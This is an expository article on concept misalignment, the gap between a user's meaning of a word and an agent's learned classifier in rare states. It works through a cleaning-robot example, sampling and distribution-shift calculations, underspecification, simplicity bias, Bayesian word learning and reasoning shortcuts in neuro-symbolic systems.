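# When a User's Word and an Agent's Learned Concept Disagree in Rare States

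## The problem and the terms needed to state it

People who want a machine to follow instructions often have to teach it what their words mean, usually by example. A person labels some situations as cases of a word and others as not, and a learning algorithm uses those labels to fit a classifier, a program that takes in a situation and returns yes or no. The agent (a robot, a game-playing program, any software that acts) then uses the classifier to interpret the word in instructions. The classifier may agree with the person in every ordinary situation but disagree in unusual ones.

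In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem comes before the better-known problem of giving AI systems human values, because people and machines cannot agree on values while they mean different things by the words for them. Their examples include an image classifier whose learned concept of "wolf" was the snow behind the wolves, and a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing a street away from a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the system having no concept of jaywalking.

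An invented case makes the structure plain. A building manager wants a cleaning robot to keep off "wet floor". She gives it 60 labelled photographs, 30 of wet floor and 30 of dry. Her caretaker is conscientious, so a yellow warning sign stands beside every wet patch in the photographs, and no dry floor has one. A classifier can reach a perfect score on these photographs by detecting water. It can also reach a perfect score by detecting yellow signs, and a large yellow sign is much easier to find in an image than a faint gloss on pale tile. Suppose training ends with the sign rule. Nothing need go wrong for months, until the robot meets one of these:

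| Situation | Manager's answer to "is this wet floor?" | Output of the sign rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet patch, no sign | Yes | No | The robot drives through the water |
| Sign left standing on dry floor | No | Yes | The floor stays dirty |
| Spilled oil, no sign | Yes, once she thinks about it | No | The robot spreads the oil |
| Floor merely damp, no sign | She hesitates | No | The robot crosses |

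The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a more radical version of the point. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or anything else that fits the same evidence. Rane and colleagues conclude that fluent use of a word does not prove a shared concept. The robot's problem is milder than the linguist's, because a single photograph of a puddle without a sign would have ruled out the sign rule, but nobody took one.

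### Definitions

A *state* is the situation the agent is in at one moment, as its sensors or simulator describe it. For the cleaning robot, one camera frame will do. Call the set of all states *S*. The *user's concept*, *U*, is the set of states to which the user would apply the word after looking carefully. The *learned concept*, *L*, is the set of states for which the trained classifier returns yes. A *disagreement* is a state, or a region of states, where the two give different answers. All the disagreements together form the set

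*D* = (*U* without *L*) ∪ (*L* without *U*).

The left-hand part contains the misses, such as the puddle with no sign, and the right-hand part contains the false alarms, such as the sign on dry floor. Misses and false alarms are seldom equally harmful.

The labelled examples came from some distribution *P* over states, here the scenes that a photographer would meet in a building with a careful caretaker. Any single camera frame has almost no probability under *P*, so rarity is defined by region. A *rare state* is one in a region with little or no total probability under *P*, such as all the frames with water and no sign. If that region makes up one scene in a thousand, a classifier that is wrong everywhere in it and nowhere else is still 99.9% accurate on fresh examples from *P*. If the building then runs out of signs and the region grows to one scene in twenty, the error rate rises to 5%,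 although neither *U* nor *L* has changed.

Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, use almost the same set-up for an agent in a simple version of Minecraft. A concept is true or false in each state, and its *grounding*, the link between the word and the things it should pick out, is a binary classifier that takes in an image of the state. They assume "concept rarity", meaning that a concept is true in only a small share of all states. The term describes how widely a word applies, which doesn't determine whether the states it applies to are familiar or strange.

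States are rare for different reasons, and the reason affects what anyone can do about it. The agent has never visited some of them. If the robot has never entered the loading bay, its records hold no frame of oil on concrete, and labelling the records won't add one. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that robotics groups mostly collect expert demonstrations of success, and that gathering dangerous situations on purpose may put people and robots in harm's way. Some dangerous states will therefore stay unvisited.

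The agent visits other states, but nobody labels them. The robot may have passed a puddle with no sign every Tuesday and stored the frames among hundreds of thousands of others. The manager has looked at 60 of the stored frames. Asking her about a single frame would expose the disagreement, if someone picked the right one.

The damp floor is different because the manager herself might say yes in the morning and no after lunch. The edge of *U* is blurred there, so it is doubtful that the classifier can be wrong at all. A state can be both borderline and unvisited, which makes it easy to mistake a user's indecision for a classifier's error. Finding out how often people's meanings blur in this way would require experiments on people.

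### Three neighbouring problems

Random label error looks like disagreement in a table of results. Suppose the manager enters three of the 60 labels wrong by accident. These errors can occur anywhere, and their effect tends to average out as more labels are added. A disagreement, however, is confined to one region and consistently goes in one direction, and another thousand photographs from the same tidy building would not remove it.

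Real data mix the two. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined a collection of 11,788 bird photographs that researchers routinely use to test concept classifiers. One paid annotator labelled each photograph for attributes such as wing colour. Later users replaced those labels with a majority vote per species, so every bird of a species has the same list of attributes. The two sets of labels match on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. The match rises only to about 84% among labels that annotators marked as certain, which suggests that hesitant annotation does not explain most of the gap. Annotators can be certain and wrong, but much of the mismatch is clearly systematic, because the species list includes a leg colour when the photograph hides the legs, or leaves out the plumage of the less common sex.

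A wrong goal whose terms the agent understands correctly is harder to tell apart from disagreement, because both can produce the same behaviour. Many systems that learn from demonstrations score a state as *R*(*s*) = *θ*·*φ*(*s*), where *φ* lists measurable features of the state and *θ* gives the weight the user puts on each. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, take the features as given and study errors in the weights. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, and the robot later carries coffee uncomfortably close to it. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether she didn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention. In both cases, she and the robot mean the same thing by "distance to the laptop". Disagreement, by contrast, is a difference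 in *φ*. A cleaning robot that detects water perfectly but has too small a penalty for crossing it will cross an unmarked puddle to save time. So will a robot that has the right penalty but detects signs instead of water. More demonstrations of how much the manager minds wet wheels would help only the first robot.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper on systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, states the same division as two conditions. A proof that a system obeys its rules protects the user only if the rules capture what the user wanted and the system's computations match the meaning of the symbols in those rules. The paper cites a driving model that must stop for pedestrians and red lights but can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. The model still stops whenever it should. The fault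 appears when engineers reuse its concepts in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross on red and so could fail to stop for pedestrians.

The last related problem is a missing word, where the agent has no classifier for the user's term. In the Minecraft case, the user wants the agent to stay out of a storage area, but the agent's vocabulary lacks "in storage area". The user discovers this gap when they try the word, whereas a disagreement can go unnoticed because the user and the agent both already have the word.

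A loosely related problem arises with requests to chatbots. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes a person who asks for a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has bold shapes and little text in mind, but gets bright colours and cartoons. The paper calls this "conceptual misalignment" and regards both readings as valid. The person can see the poster and object, whereas there may be nobody watching when the robot reaches the puddle.

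### Why agents have a layer of words

An agent could avoid this trouble by doing without the user's words, but *Symbols as a Lingua Franca* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that the alternatives are worse. People could learn to read the agent's internal representations, which the paper dismisses as a poor way to design our own future. Or both sides could exchange raw data such as images, videos and recordings of motion. That works for skills that people find hard to put into words, but for a preference that fits in one sentence it imposes an "intolerably high cognitive load". The manager would have to compare clip after clip of robot journeys until the system inferred that she dislikes wet wheels.

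The argument allows for an agent that makes all its decisions using representations no one can read, without reasoning in symbols, and uses a separate layer of human words to take advice and give explanations. People have to supply these words, because there is little reason to expect the abstractions a learning system forms for its own efficiency to match human ones.

Later work in robotics has strengthened the case. Engineers have traditionally defined safety as avoiding a set of physical states, such as collisions. Sinha and colleagues observe that a household robot must also avoid handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and that this danger can't be detected from geometry alone. No one can list all such cases in advance.

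*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a mobile robot that accepts spoken-style limits, such as "do not go under tables", while it runs. A language model turns the sentence into a structured entry with an object, a buffer distance and speed limits. A perception module then finds the object in the camera images and converts the entry into a set of forbidden states. A filter simulates the robot's possible paths and overrides commands that lead too near that set. In the terms used here, the forbidden set depends on *L*. If the perception module overlooks a glass table, the set will omit the space under it, and the filter will not stop the robot from going there.

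Evidence that words steer such a system does not show where the system draws their boundaries. In the two-object scenes of *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned filter treated the object named in the instruction differently from the unnamed one, so it was not simply avoiding everything. This shows that the word affects how the filter treats ordinary objects.

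Kambhampati and colleagues concede that any learned grounding will be "noisy at best". A classifier can return yes when the concept is absent, so a system that relies on it must either tolerate the noise or go back to the user. They worry less about everyday words because people generally agree about them and crowd workers can label them. But "noise" understates the difficulty. The sign rule makes the same mistake at every unsigned puddle, and a planner built to tolerate occasional random mistakes would have no defence against that.

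### Concept bottleneck models

Much of the experimental work uses one design, the *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived for modern neural networks. The model has the form *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps an input *x* to scores for a list of named concepts and *f* maps only those scores to a final answer. In one of the paper's two tasks, *g* scores ten clinical signs in a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs, and *f* grades the arthritis. In the other, *g* scores 112 attributes of a bird and *f* names the species. A cleaning robot built this way would score "wet floor", "carpet" and "person nearby" from a camera frame, then use the scores to choose between mopping and going around the spot.

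The attraction is the *intervention*. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that score, and the grade changes accordingly. The overwriting helps only if *f* takes the score to mean what the radiologist means by it, and that depends on training. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- *Independent* training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to the true concept values. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
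- *Sequential* training fits *g* first, freezes it, and then fits *f* to the scores that *g* actually produces, errors included.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising task loss + *λ* × concept loss. The number *λ* sets the price of departing from the concept labels. As *λ* approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and as *λ* grows without limit it approaches the sequential scheme.

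| Training | Species error (birds) | Average concept error (birds) | Arthritis grade error (0–3 scale, root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concept training | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

On birds, joint training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. It does so by letting the final task reshape the concepts, which can change their meaning. In a side experiment on the x-rays, with *λ* at only 0.01, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made the grades slightly *worse*. The score labelled "bone spur" no longer matched the radiologist's meaning, and *f* had learned to use whatever information the score contained instead. Researchers use the term *leakage* for information in a concept score that helps predict the final answer but isn't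 part of the concept.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, describes the resulting trade-off. Joint training is vulnerable to leakage. Sequential training reduces leakage, but users who intervene do not know what range of scores *f* was trained on. Independent training suits interventions best but may need concept labels for both parts.

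None of the three schemes would prevent the cleaning robot's error. Its concept labels were all correct, but the sign rule fits them all too, so even independent training can produce a sign detector labelled "wet floor". Knab and colleagues distinguish deciding what a concept means from connecting it to patterns in the input. The robot fails at the connection, as does a model that uses grass to identify "outdoors". Measuring concept accuracy on held-out examples may not reveal this failure. Koh and colleagues note that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can score well on a skewed validation set, and a validation set from the manager's building would be skewed in that way.

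### Kinds of evidence

Four bodies of work bear on these disagreements, and each answers a different question. Mathematical results establish which readings of a concept remain possible, under stated assumptions, after a set of labels or a run of correct decisions, but they rarely settle which of those readings a real network will adopt. Image experiments can test this, because a researcher can alter one attribute of a picture and hold the rest nearly still. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) gave a CBM a generated picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown, and it still returned "blue crown" along with the rest of the blue jay's usual attributes. Misreading a picture has no consequences, so the effect on behaviour has to be studied in agents. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an agent that earned reasonable scores in the video game Kangaroo while its concept "left of ladder" responded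 to ladders on the wrong platform. Agent experiments mostly run in simulators, often with a simulated user. The user in the Minecraft study of Soni and colleagues is a program that answers every query correctly, so the agent's perfect record on ten maps is little evidence of how a person would judge an unusual frame. Studies of human labellers can measure *U* itself and how firm its boundary is, but not what any particular classifier has learned.

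## What a small set of labels can and cannot settle

The manager's 60 photographs included no puddle without a sign, which would have been likely even if she had chosen them at random.

### How often labels miss a region

Suppose a region of states has total probability *p* under *P*, and the *n* labelled examples are independent random draws from *P*. One draw misses the region with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* draws miss it with probability

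(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If unsigned puddles make up 0.5% of scenes, 60 labels miss every one of them about 74% of the time.

| Region's share of states | Chance that 60 labels miss it | Chance that 300 labels miss it | Labels needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | under 0.001% | 59 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 74% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3/*p*, so a region half as common needs twice as many labels. A building also has more than one rare region. With 20 separate regions of 0.5% each, 598 labels would still miss one of them on average. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it underestimates how many labels most real data would need. Sixty consecutive frames from a robot rolling down one corridor show roughly one scene, so labeling all of them provides little more information than labeling one.

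By the same formula, a classifier with a true error rate of *e* gets through 60 random test states without a mistake with probability (1 − *e*)⁶⁰, which is 5% when *e* is 4.9%. A perfect score on 60 states therefore rules out only error rates above about 4.9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A classifier that is wrong at every unsigned puddle and right everywhere else would get a perfect score about three times in four.

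### When the agent leaves familiar ground

Running out of signs would raise the robot's error rate, and a change of shift can raise it much further. Suppose the manager moves the robot to the night shift in winter, when melted snow covers the entrance hall and the caretaker has gone home. Water with no sign beside it appears in 40% of the frames, so the error rate rises from 0.5% to 40%.

The general relation is short. Let *Q* be the new distribution, and let the *density ratio* *w*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*)/*P*(*s*) say how many times more common a state is under *Q* than under *P*. Provided the right answer in each state stays the same,

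error under *Q* = average over *P* of [*w*(*s*) × (1 if the classifier is wrong at *s*, otherwise 0)].

If *w* never exceeds some number *W*, it follows that

error under *Q* ≤ *W* × error under *P*.

On the night shift *W* is 40%/0.5% = 80, and the bound gives 80 × 0.5% = 40%. The robot's error rate equals the bound because all its errors occur where the ratio is highest. If the same number of errors had been spread evenly over all scenes, the error rate would have stayed at 0.5% after the move, so a concentrated disagreement is more dangerous than random mistakes with the same average.

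To use the bound to guarantee at most 5% error at night, the manager would need a daytime error rate below 0.0625%, and confirming that would take about 4,800 random daytime test states without a mistake. For a place the robot has never entered, such as the loading bay, *P* is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the bound gives no protection. An agent's own choices can also cause the shift without a manager, especially when training pushes the agent to maximise a learned reward.

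Engineers can also use the relation to predict the new error rate, by weighting each old test state by its density ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a limit on how far an estimated ratio can distort such a prediction. But *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that the true ratio is usually unknown, and that corrections built on an estimate can be fragile even when the shift looks minor. A simpler problem is that the old test set may contain no unsigned puddle. The manager then has no state to which the weight of 80 applies, and the corrected error estimate is still zero.

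### What decides the unlabelled regions

Take any classifier that fits all the labels, pick a region that contains no labelled state, and reverse the classifier's answers there. The result fits the labels just as well. Ten such regions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classifiers with identical records. (An agent that gets feedback only on its final decisions faces a larger version of this problem, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts.)

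The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the logical point in 1955 with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words give conflicting predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains that Goodman wanted to know why people accept "all emeralds are green" as a reasonable conjecture and reject "all emeralds are grue" when the evidence supports both equally. He was not asking for proof that the future will resemble the past.

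*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives Goodman's answer to the natural reply that "green" is simpler than "grue". He argued that simplicity depends on the language. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green afterwards) would have to mention the date to define "green".

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines *inductive bias* as the assumptions a learner uses to generalise from limited examples. A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, its training procedure and whatever it learned earlier. People's biases have a common origin in evolution, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the possibility that deep networks have different ones, since they exploit features that people find incomprehensible.

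*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, an epidemic forecast, early case counts determine only the growth rate, *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the time a person stays infectious. Many pairs of *β* and *D* have the same growth rate and fit the early counts identically, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

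For their image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

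They also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Two copies gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Harder images produce more disagreement anyway, so the researchers checked whether chance could explain the spread in accuracy between copies. Chance was a plausible explanation on ordinary images (*p* = 0.203) but an unlikely one on ObjectNet (*p* = 0.002). Some copies were better than others at unusual photographs, and the ordinary test did not show which ones.

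D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data, where the most accurate model has to use the wrong cue. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have reflected knowledge that was not in the photograph, so ignoring it would have made the classifier less accurate. The cleaning robot could face either problem. If every puddle is visible in the frames, a water detector would score as well as a sign detector, and training happened to produce the sign detector. But if the caretaker also puts signs beside films of water too thin for the camera to detect, the sign detector is more accurate on the training data, and more photographs from that building would strengthen the wrong rule.

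Recent work tries to measure underspecification. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to statistical comparisons of models and simulates how much more evidence researchers then need to call one model better. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test, such as the unsigned puddle in the manager's case, that can decide between two models with the same record.

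### Why the simple rule usually wins

The random seed only partly determines which of several equally good rules a neural network learns. Networks also tend to favour simple rules over complicated ones, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. If yellow signs are easier to learn than water for all 50 copies of a classifier, all 50 will learn the sign rule, and comparing them will not reveal that the water rule fits the labels equally well.

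Researchers had documented the tendency well before anyone could say when it would lead a network astray. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict it. They treat learning as compression. A learner pays a fixed price in bits to describe its rule, and then a further price for each label that the rule predicts imperfectly. With *N* labels,

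total cost = bits to describe the rule + *N* × average wasted bits per label.

When labels are few, the first term dominates and the cheap rule wins. A more accurate but more complicated rule takes over at

*N* = (extra bits to describe the complicated rule) ÷ (bits per label that it saves).

To test this, they trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's shape determined the answer, while its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. They estimated the complexity of each rule from how quickly a network could learn it, then trained fresh networks on data sets of different sizes to find the size at which they switched from colour to shape. Across all configurations, including a second set-up with a different kind of clue, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas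 the theory predicts an abrupt change. The task was also artificial, and its clues were much easier to separate than those in a photograph of a corridor.

Still, the formula shows that one example from the rare region may not be enough, though the missed-region calculation might suggest it is. Say half the manager's frames show wet floor, and 0.5% of all frames show it without a sign. A sign rule that allows for occasional exceptions then uses about 0.04 more bits per label than a perfect water rule. If the water rule itself takes 200 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it gives a shorter total description only after about 4,900 labels, when the manager has labelled roughly 25 unsigned puddles. If the labelled frames include no unsigned puddles, the sign rule uses no extra bits per label, and the water rule never overtakes it.

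Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data shortens the description of the complicated rule. A network that already represents water well would need fewer of the manager's labels to settle on that rule.

More data can also do harm. In the second set-up, small watermarks revealed which of several sources each image came from, and knowing the source allowed better guesses of the label than shape alone. The watermarks were hard to learn, so the networks relied on shape when the data set was medium-sized. With more data, they relied on the watermarks instead. A cleaning robot could similarly learn the tile pattern of the one corridor that is always wet, and then fail in a building with different tiles.

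### Why people manage with so few examples

Children learn words from far fewer than 60 examples, so the argument above may seem too strong. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes an experiment in which an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many of the children worked out from one or two requests that "chromium" meant the olive green of the other tray, and about half remembered the pairing roughly five weeks later.

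The best-known explanation comes from Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*. A learner starts with a set of candidate meanings, each of which picks out a set of things, and gives every candidate *h* a prior probability. It then multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of seeing those examples if *h* were the true meaning. Tenenbaum assumes that the examples are random draws from the true concept. If *h* covers |*h*| things, each particular thing has a 1/|*h*| chance of coming up, so for *n* examples

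likelihood of *h* = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ if all the examples fall under *h*, and 0 otherwise.

This is the *size principle*. Among the meanings that fit the examples, smaller ones become more likely relative to larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum illustrate it with a made-up word. After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", a learner may reasonably think the word means "dog". After four Dalmatians, "Dalmatian" looks more likely. The examples still fit "dog", but four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if any dog could have turned up.

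Tenenbaum tested the idea on six people, who saw between 2 and 50 dots on a screen and guessed the rectangle the dots came from. They drew it well outside the dots when the dots were few or widely spread, and closer in as the number grew. Only the Bayesian model with the size principle matched this pattern. Without the size principle, the model would leave the same margin every time, and a learner that always picks the smallest rectangle that fits would leave none. The sample was small, and the instructions told participants that the dots were random examples from the rectangle, which is the assumption the model needs.

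That assumption is dangerous for the robot. Suppose the manager uses "wet floor" for 12 equally common kinds of scene, two of which have no sign. The narrower meaning, "wet floor with a sign", covers the other ten, so each photograph of a signed puddle is 12/10 = 1.2 times as probable under it. Twenty such photographs shift the odds in favour of the narrow meaning by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, and the manager's 30 wet photographs shift them by about 237 to 1. This reasoning would be sound if she had sampled at random from everything she calls wet floor, because 20 draws would miss both unsigned kinds only 2.6% of the time. But she took her photographs in a building where a careful caretaker puts out signs, so each additional one makes the learner more confident of a meaning she doesn't intend.

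The result is different if the frames come from wherever the robot happened to be and the manager only answers yes or no. What she means by the word has no effect on where the robot was. The answer at every signed puddle is "yes" under both meanings, so both have a likelihood of 1, and the odds between them are unchanged after 20 labels or 20,000. Tenenbaum calls this version "weak Bayes" and considers it the natural model when the learner or a random process picks what to label. An ordinary classifier is in much the same position, since it learns which answer goes with which state but doesn't model how the states were chosen. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* describes the equivalent for grammar, where a learner that only sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical gets no evidence from the absence of a construction.

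People sometimes notice who chose the examples. In *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning*, Xu and Tenenbaum found that learners applied a new word only to the objects most like the examples when a knowledgeable teacher had picked the examples, but not when the learners had picked them themselves. The examples were the same in both conditions, as *The Intentional Selection Assumption* notes, so the objects alone cannot explain the difference. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when they knew the examples came from the category itself, but not consistently.

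Applying the size principle also requires a list of candidate meanings. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave five language models a game in which a hidden program produces numbers up to 100 and the player judges which other numbers it would produce. After 2, 16 and 4, people favour "powers of two" over "even numbers". With only the basic instructions, the models mostly did no better than simple baselines, and one of them, Llama-3-8B, answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. When the prompt listed properties of each number, such as being even or a power of two, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's. GPT-4o could already identify nearly all of those properties when asked about them directly, but without the list it had not applied them to the examples. All five models date from 2024 or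 earlier, so newer ones may not need the list.

This largely answers the objection from children. Xu and Tenenbaum show that a learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior probability would conclude that a word applies only to the examples it has seen. A learner can generalise from a few examples only because it gives almost all the logically possible meanings a prior probability at or near zero. A child and a parent start with much the same meanings in mind, and the parent usually picks examples to be understood. A robot that learns from its own stored frames cannot count on shared meanings or on examples chosen to help it understand.

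The manager can pick a better example. If she gives the label "yes" to one puddle that has no sign, and the learner takes her labels as correct, the likelihood of "wet floor with a sign" falls to zero, no matter how many puddles with signs came before or who chose them.

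## Concepts learned only from correct decisions

The manager can correct the robot with one photograph of an unsigned puddle because the manager is labelling the word itself. Many systems never get such labels. A company that builds self-driving cars may have years of video showing when good drivers stopped, and it knows the traffic rules, but paying people to mark every pedestrian and red light in the footage would be expensive. Its engineers can instead write down the rule for stopping, supply the right decision for each frame, and train the system to find meanings for "pedestrian" and "red light" that make the rule produce those decisions.

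*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews what can go wrong when concepts are learned only from correct decisions. In the systems it covers, a neural network called the *concept extractor* turns an image into values for named concepts, and a fixed layer of logic applies the rule to those values. Training changes only the extractor. If the extractor learns wrong meanings for the concepts that still produce the right decisions, it has learned a *reasoning shortcut*.

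### The driving example

The rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light" uses two yes/no concepts, so there are four possible true situations: neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. In each, the extractor reports one of these four. A *map* lists what it reports in each true situation, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps.

On a clear street the car must go, and the only report that leads to "go" is "neither". In each of the other three situations the car must stop, and any of three reports leads to that. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps give perfect decisions. One is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts, two of which appear here:

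| True situation | Right decision | Intended report | Shortcut: every reason to stop is a red light | Shortcut: the two concepts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Red light only |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only | Red light only | Pedestrian only |
| Both | Stop | Both | Red light only | Both |

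More video would not help, because the count already assumes unlimited frames of all four situations. If the video were less varied and never showed a pedestrian at a red light, the extractor could output anything for that situation, and the number of maps that fit would rise to 36.

Labelling the concepts in the pedestrian-only and red-light-only frames fixes two more rows of the table and leaves three maps, which differ only in frames with both a pedestrian and a red light. In those frames the extractor may report "both", "pedestrian only" or "red light only", and the car stops in every case. A network that recognises each separately will probably report both when they appear together, but nothing in its training requires that.

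The error surfaces when engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance, the case mentioned earlier. In an emergency the ambulance may pass a red light if no pedestrian is on the road, so its decision depends only on the pedestrian report. Of the 27 maps, 15 send it towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another 8 always stop for pedestrians but also stop at a red light when the crossing is empty. Only 4 get every emergency decision right. (These are counts of possibilities. The chance that a network learns a dangerous map depends on its inductive bias.)

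One of the three maps that remain after the labelling is still dangerous. It outputs "red light only" when a pedestrian is standing at a red light, so the ambulance drives on. An extractor using this map would pass every test on ordinary driving, and every emergency test in which the pedestrian and the red light appeared separately. Its explanations would also be wrong when both are present, because they would attribute the stop to the light alone.

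### Why training leaves the shortcuts in place

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, defined reasoning shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective. In DeepProbLog, one of the standard designs, the extractor gives a probability to each combination of concepts, and

probability of a decision = sum of the probabilities of all combinations that lead to it.

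Training raises the probability of the right decision. Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian and no red light. One extractor gives "pedestrian only" a probability of 98%, another gives "red light only" 98%, and both give "neither" the remaining 2%. Both extractors get the same score because each gives "stop" a probability of 98%. More data or longer training can remove ordinary errors because they lower the training score, but a shortcut like the second extractor's can already have the best possible score.

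The number of shortcuts grows quickly. When *M* combinations lead to the same decision, that decision multiplies the number of maps that produce perfect decisions by *M*ᴹ, provided all *M* combinations occur in training and the extractor can learn any map. Three combinations led to "stop", which gave 3³ = 27 maps. Adding stop signs as a third reason to stop raises the number of combinations to seven and the number of maps to 7⁷ = 823,543.

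The counting formula depends on four things, which Marconato and colleagues identified in 2023 as the root causes:

- *The rule.* If two bits *a* and *b* determine the answer 2*a* + *b*, each of the four combinations has its own answer and there are no shortcuts. With "*a* or *b*", three combinations share one answer.
- *The situations in the training data.* Given only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read handwritten 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, and both sums still come out right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.
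- *The training objective.* It may reward correct decisions alone, or also something that a shortcut would spoil.
- *The maps the extractor can learn.* A network that looks at each digit separately can't confuse the left digit with the right one, while a network that takes in both at once can.

A theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), restated in Marconato and colleagues' overview, shows that correct decisions may not limit errors in the learned concepts. The theorem uses the number of concept combinations each decision rules out, averaged over the training data. This average is highest, at the total number of combinations minus one, when every decision leaves only one possible combination. If the average is lower and the extractor can learn any map, some extractor has no decision error but unlimited concept error. (Concept error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true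 concepts, so it has no upper limit.) In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations but "stop" rules out only one, so if the data include a stop, the average is below three and decision error alone cannot bound concept error.

Correct decisions identify the intended concepts under certain conditions. Each image must have one correct set of concept values, each set must lead to one decision, and there must be no shortcuts. The logic layer must also make the system less confident in its decision when probability is spread over concept values that lead to different decisions. Any extractor with the best possible training score then outputs the intended concepts. The result assumes unlimited data and covers only situations that occur in those data.

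The overview describes a finite-data guarantee by Wang and colleagues (2023) for tasks in which one network processes each of *k* objects separately. The guarantee requires that *k* copies of one value never give the same answer as *k* copies of another. Addition meets this condition because, for example, 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ. Exclusive or (XOR), which is true when two bits differ, does not, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 both give "false". When the condition holds, the bound on concept error shrinks with the *k*-th root of the decision error, so with two digits, cutting decision errors from 4% to 1% only halves the bound.

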